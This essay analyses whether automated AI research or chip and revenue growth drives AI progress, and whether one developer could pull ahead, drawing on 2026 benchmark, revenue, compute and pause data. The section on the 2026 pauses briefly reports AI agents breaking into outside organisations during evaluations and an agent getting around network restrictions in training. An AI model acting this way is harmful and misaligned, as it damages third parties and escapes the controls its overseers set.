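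Suppose each improvement at one of two developers leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Alone, each developer has a reproduction number of 0.7, so the effects of any improvement die away. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the effects grow. If the first developer makes an improvement of size 1, the next cycle produces an improvement of 0.7 at that company and 0.4 at its rival. The cycle after that produces 0.65 and 0.56. The total per cycle rises from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, while the difference between the companies falls from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09. Progress therefore accelerates, while the first developer's new improvements soon become only slightly larger than its rival's.

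If the first developer stops sharing but keeps learning from the second, the combined number drops back to 0.7, because the first developer's discoveries can no longer go to its rival and come back improved. The first developer keeps more of its lead, but both developers stop accelerating. A developer loses much less by keeping secrets if its own number is already above 1, since it can then accelerate without help.

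## Which observations would tell the two apart, and what do they show so far?

The question of which feedback loop matters needs a separate test from the question of who benefits. If AI kept improving at full speed for two years after chip deliveries stopped, that would be strong evidence that research is the loop that matters, but it would not show who benefits. If instead one company led every ranking by a wider margin each year, its lead could have come from research, sales or both.

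### Tests for the number of loops

| Observation | If research is the main loop | If sales and chips matter as much | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's computing power stays fixed for a year or more | Progress continues at about the same pace, or speeds up | Progress slows noticeably | The developer moves chips from customers to research, or copies rivals whose supply is still growing |
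| Funding or chip deliveries fall | Little changes | Progress slows after a delay | Cash reserves and chips already on order hide the effect |
| A developer stops using its best AI for research but keeps its chips and customers | Progress drops sharply | Progress drops a little | The stoppage is short, or staff switch to a slightly older model |

No leading developer has gone through the first test, because all of them have kept adding chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest. It found that progress had roughly doubled while training compute kept growing at its old pace. This finding favours the research loop, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

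The second test may have begun in the autumn of 2026, when investors became much more reluctant to finance AI. OpenAI's cash and Anthropic's long contracts will probably delay any effect on their models until at least 2027. Local opposition to data centres could also provide evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That sum is small compared with what the leading developers plan to spend on compute, and a developer that loses one site can rent at another.

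We can also compare developers that have different amounts of computing power. Some Chinese developers have less than a tenth as much as the leading American developers. If better algorithms could make up for the difference, Chinese models should sometimes lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

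Chips clearly matter, though Chinese developers' seven-month lag is short for such a large shortage. They stay close partly by copying research that ran on American chips, so their lag doesn't show how fast a developer would progress with few chips and nobody to learn from, which a test of the research loop would need to measure.

### Tests for the number of winners

| Observation | If one developer pulls away | If rivals keep up | What could mislead |
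|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times and capability gaps | The gap grows, even if the lead time doesn't | Both stay steady or shrink | Different indexes give different lags |
| The developer in first place | It stops changing | It keeps changing | A company can replace its own leading model many times |
| The distance between a developer's best internal model and its best released one | It grows most at the leader | It stays small, or grows equally everywhere | Safety tests also delay releases, and outsiders rarely see internal models |
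| Shares of revenue and computing power | One company's share keeps rising | Shares stay divided or move back and forth | A fast-growing company may only be catching up, and companies count revenue differently |

### Seventeen leading models, far fewer leading companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, which makes it sound like a fierce contest between companies.

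But the count is of models rather than companies. According to the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published with it, first place changed seven times between June 2025 and June 2026, and in five of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for the whole year except 23 days in November and December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. We'd expect a short median tenure when the leading company releases models often, whether or not another company is close behind.

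OpenAI's small lead is the better evidence that rivals kept up. These are three developers' best scores at four dates, from the same data.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Distance from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.2 | 144.3 | 5.7 |
| End of December 2025 | 154.7 | 153.4 | 149.6 | 5.1 |
| End of April 2026 | 161.3 | 155.1 | 156.3 | 6.2 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 161.3 | 155.1 | 161.0 | 6.2 |

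Six points is about five months of progress at the usual rate of 15 points a year. The gap hardly changed over ten months, and Anthropic rose from third place to within a fraction of a point of first.

Such small differences are not reliable. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's first lead since 2024. In the data behind the count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, so the leader does not change. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores from time to time as it adds benchmarks and models, and it counts any rise in the best estimate as a new leader. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that allows direct comparisons between two models, which should make it easier to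 tell real changes of leader from noise.

Later scores put the leaders closer together. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's new model 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software score may matter more for the research loop, since software is a large part of AI research. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind at 166, level with Fable 5.1.

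The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a separate index, on which first place moved between companies within weeks that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists 59 points for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 moved ahead in November with 65. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 kept its lead only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62.

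No developer had secured a lasting lead by the end of November 2026. OpenAI came closest, with a long run in first place that began in mid-2025, but two rivals were almost level with it when that run ended.

### Months behind and points behind

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leaders. Several estimates of their lag are available.

| Published | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
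|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (ECI) | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| May 2026 | General capability (ECI), since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI produced the October 2025 estimate and updated it in May. The last two come from its collection *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which is consistent with the latest figure.

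The two estimates of general capability in the table differ by only one month and one point. The later estimates cover narrower skills, at which open-weight models may have been weaker all along, so the table does not establish a rise from three months to seven.

Even those two need care, because the gap in months and the gap in points don't match well. At 15 points a year, an eight-point gap equals more than six months of progress, not four. Averaging over different models and dates may explain some of the difference, but the mismatch suggests that four months is a low estimate.

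The measured lag of open models behind closed ones can depend heavily on the index used. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, in June 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, it matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). On Epoch AI's scores, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2. Since changing the index can double the lag, a one-month change between two surveys is weak evidence that anyone is falling behind.

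GLM-5.2 also shows the difference between lead time and capability gap. Its score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index put it 3.4 months behind the closed models, but by then the best of them, Fable 5, scored 60. The same lag means a wider gap when progress is faster. If the leaders gain 15 ECI points a year, a follower four months behind trails by five points and would need a little more than twice the training compute to catch up. If they speed up to 30 points a year, a four-month lag becomes a ten-point gap, and the follower would need nearly five times the compute.

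Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. If they are right, a developer can be months behind on benchmarks and still compete for much of the revenue that pays for the next model. A better test of this would be whether customers switch to these models.

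Whether one company wins depends most on the gaps between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which none of these lags measures. Developers of open-weight models could fall far behind while those three stayed level.

### Who has the revenue and the chips?

Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from 26% in 2025 to about 63% in the third quarter of 2026. The second figure is somewhat too high because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently, but the increase is still large.

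Anthropic's growth fits both views. It more than doubled its share within a year, which may mean it is starting to pull away from its rivals. But it did so by overtaking OpenAI, which had far more users and almost three times its revenue, and that is hard to explain if leads reinforce themselves. The next year or two should be more informative. If Anthropic's share keeps climbing towards 90%, that would favour concentrated returns, while a swing back to OpenAI would count against them. Ideally the comparison would also include Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from other products.

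Comparable estimates of computing power for the five largest American developers exist for only one date, the end of 2025. Of the five companies' combined total, OpenAI had 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 20%, Meta's laboratory 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Economists often summarise such shares by adding up their squares. Here the sum is about 0.22, the same as for 4.5 companies of equal size. If one developer were pulling away through the hardware it could afford, the equivalent number of companies would fall towards 1 over successive years. Anthropic's share has probably grown since the estimates were made, because its spending on compute rose steeply in the third quarter of 2026.

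The gap between these five and smaller developers is much wider and may be growing. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models had grown, though not dramatically, while Chinese models' lag in capability had stayed roughly constant. It quotes Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

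### Models that no ranking includes

A public ranking can include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's data include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in the spring of 2026, but contain no score for it. OpenAI led the index that spring, but we can't tell whether it would have led if Mythos Preview had been scored.

Gradual releases have made this problem more common. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, only to approved security customers.

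The public ranking of leading developers is still about right if the gap between internal and released models is the same for all of them, but it is misleading if one developer's gap is much larger than the others'. Suppose two companies each sell a model that scores 165, but the first has a model at 166 internally and the second has one at 175. They tie in the public ranking, although the second company's researchers are working with an assistant more than half a year ahead of the first's.

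METR's assessment of Anthropic is valuable partly because it covered three finished models that the company hadn't released. But it covered only one company at one point in time. To learn whether the gap between unreleased and released models is growing, and where, evaluators would have to repeat the assessment at several companies. They should also record when each model became good enough for internal research, which may be months before its release.

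### What happened during the pauses of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training.

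| Developer | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September |
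| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September |

The September pause is the most interesting one for working out the number of loops. An AI agent can't do much research without tools, so the pause may have switched off a good part of OpenAI's research loop while leaving its chips and customers in place. OpenAI could come close to running the third test for the number of loops by comparing how many useful experiments its staff completed before, during and after the pause, but outsiders don't have those figures.

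OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 followed. By the time Carbon appeared, GPT-6 Astra was third on Artificial Analysis's index, two points behind the leader. OpenAI was back near the top by the end of November.

The pauses were too short to show whether pausing makes a company lose its lead or has almost no effect. At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 0.6 points and two months adds 2.5. Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in September to 166 in October with no new release, so an existing model's score can change by almost as much as two months of progress would add.

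Release dates make the timing even harder to interpret. Rivals had begun work on the models they released in September well before then. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Any effect of a pause in August would be more likely to show in models released the following winter, when much else would have changed.

There was also no proper comparison group, because Anthropic had paused some of its own training during the same summer and Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. Pauses also don't happen at random. A company is most likely to pause when its models are unusually capable, so the developers that pause tend to be among the leaders already. And a company that pauses one kind of training can still use the chips for other experiments or to serve customers.

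The evidence from revenue is no clearer. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat between the end of September and the end of November, and the shelved release may have contributed. But the weak debut of GPT-6.2 would have hurt sales with or without a pause.

A six-month pause at one leading developer would be a much more useful test. At the usual pace, its rivals would gain about seven and a half points, enough to see on an index. The time the developer then took to catch up would show how much it could learn from them.

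### The data that would decide most

Most of the evidence that could settle these questions is inside AI companies. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports on a paper by OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They call for governments to have a better view of how far AI has automated AI research. They also accept that scarce computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent an intelligence explosion. We can't yet measure any of these four well enough to know whether it would.

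The most useful figure for estimating the number of winners would be the time between a method's first use at one developer and its first use at a rival. Together with dated scores for each company's best internal model, this would give the rate at which spillovers close a gap. The catch-up condition depends on that rate, which nobody has measured. Burtsev also treats the transfer of improvements between organisations as something researchers could estimate. He would measure, over successive development cycles, how much AI helps research and how much harder research is getting, rather than judge a feedback loop from the slope of a benchmark curve.

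Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like to have on the number and strength of the loops, alongside the data available now. Three items they would like would narrow the range of estimates the most.

**Research spending by input.** Developers would need to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments, data and running AI systems that do research. No public data exist on the last of these. The shares matter because the estimated strength of the research loop fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when engineers counted for only a third of research effort.

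Total spending alone is not enough to measure research effort, because the price of computing power falls quickly while salaries don't. If a developer's research budget triples in a year while the average price of what it buys drops by 20%, its research effort grows 3.75-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also triples that year, the return to research is about 0.83, rather than the 1 calculated from spending alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index along with their spending. They would also like staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior.

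**Algorithmic efficiency after 2024.** Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency by subtracting the effect of growing training compute from the rise in capability, which they can't do well without knowing the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative and gives none for the leading models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in the first half of 2026.

The estimate of tenfold yearly progress put the strength of the research loop at about 1.2. Another estimate, which also covers everything that goes into a model, is 3.5-fold and would put the loop's strength at about 0.64. Knowing how much compute was used to train recent models would narrow this range, especially if the figures included reinforcement learning after pretraining. Measurements at several model sizes would also show how much of the progress depends on larger training runs, and therefore on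 buying more chips.

A company could randomly assign staff and experimental compute to its research teams, varying the two separately, and then compare how much progress the teams made. This would be the most direct way to learn whether a shortage of compute would stop automated researchers from speeding up progress. Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers from past data.

Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of the extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

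But doubling may be too small a change to ask about. Suppose researchers and compute matter equally at the start, and doubling both doubles progress. The table shows how much adding researchers alone would increase progress, depending on how easily they can substitute for compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |
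| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 0 (close to their second estimate) | No change | No change |

A manager probably couldn't tell 1.33 from 1.47, but might well know whether ten times as many researchers would make nearly twice the progress or more than four times. For human researchers, the answer would be a guess, because no team has grown that fast with its compute fixed. For AI agents, some managers may be able to answer from experience. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used by internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, and the compute for experiments can't have grown nearly as fast.
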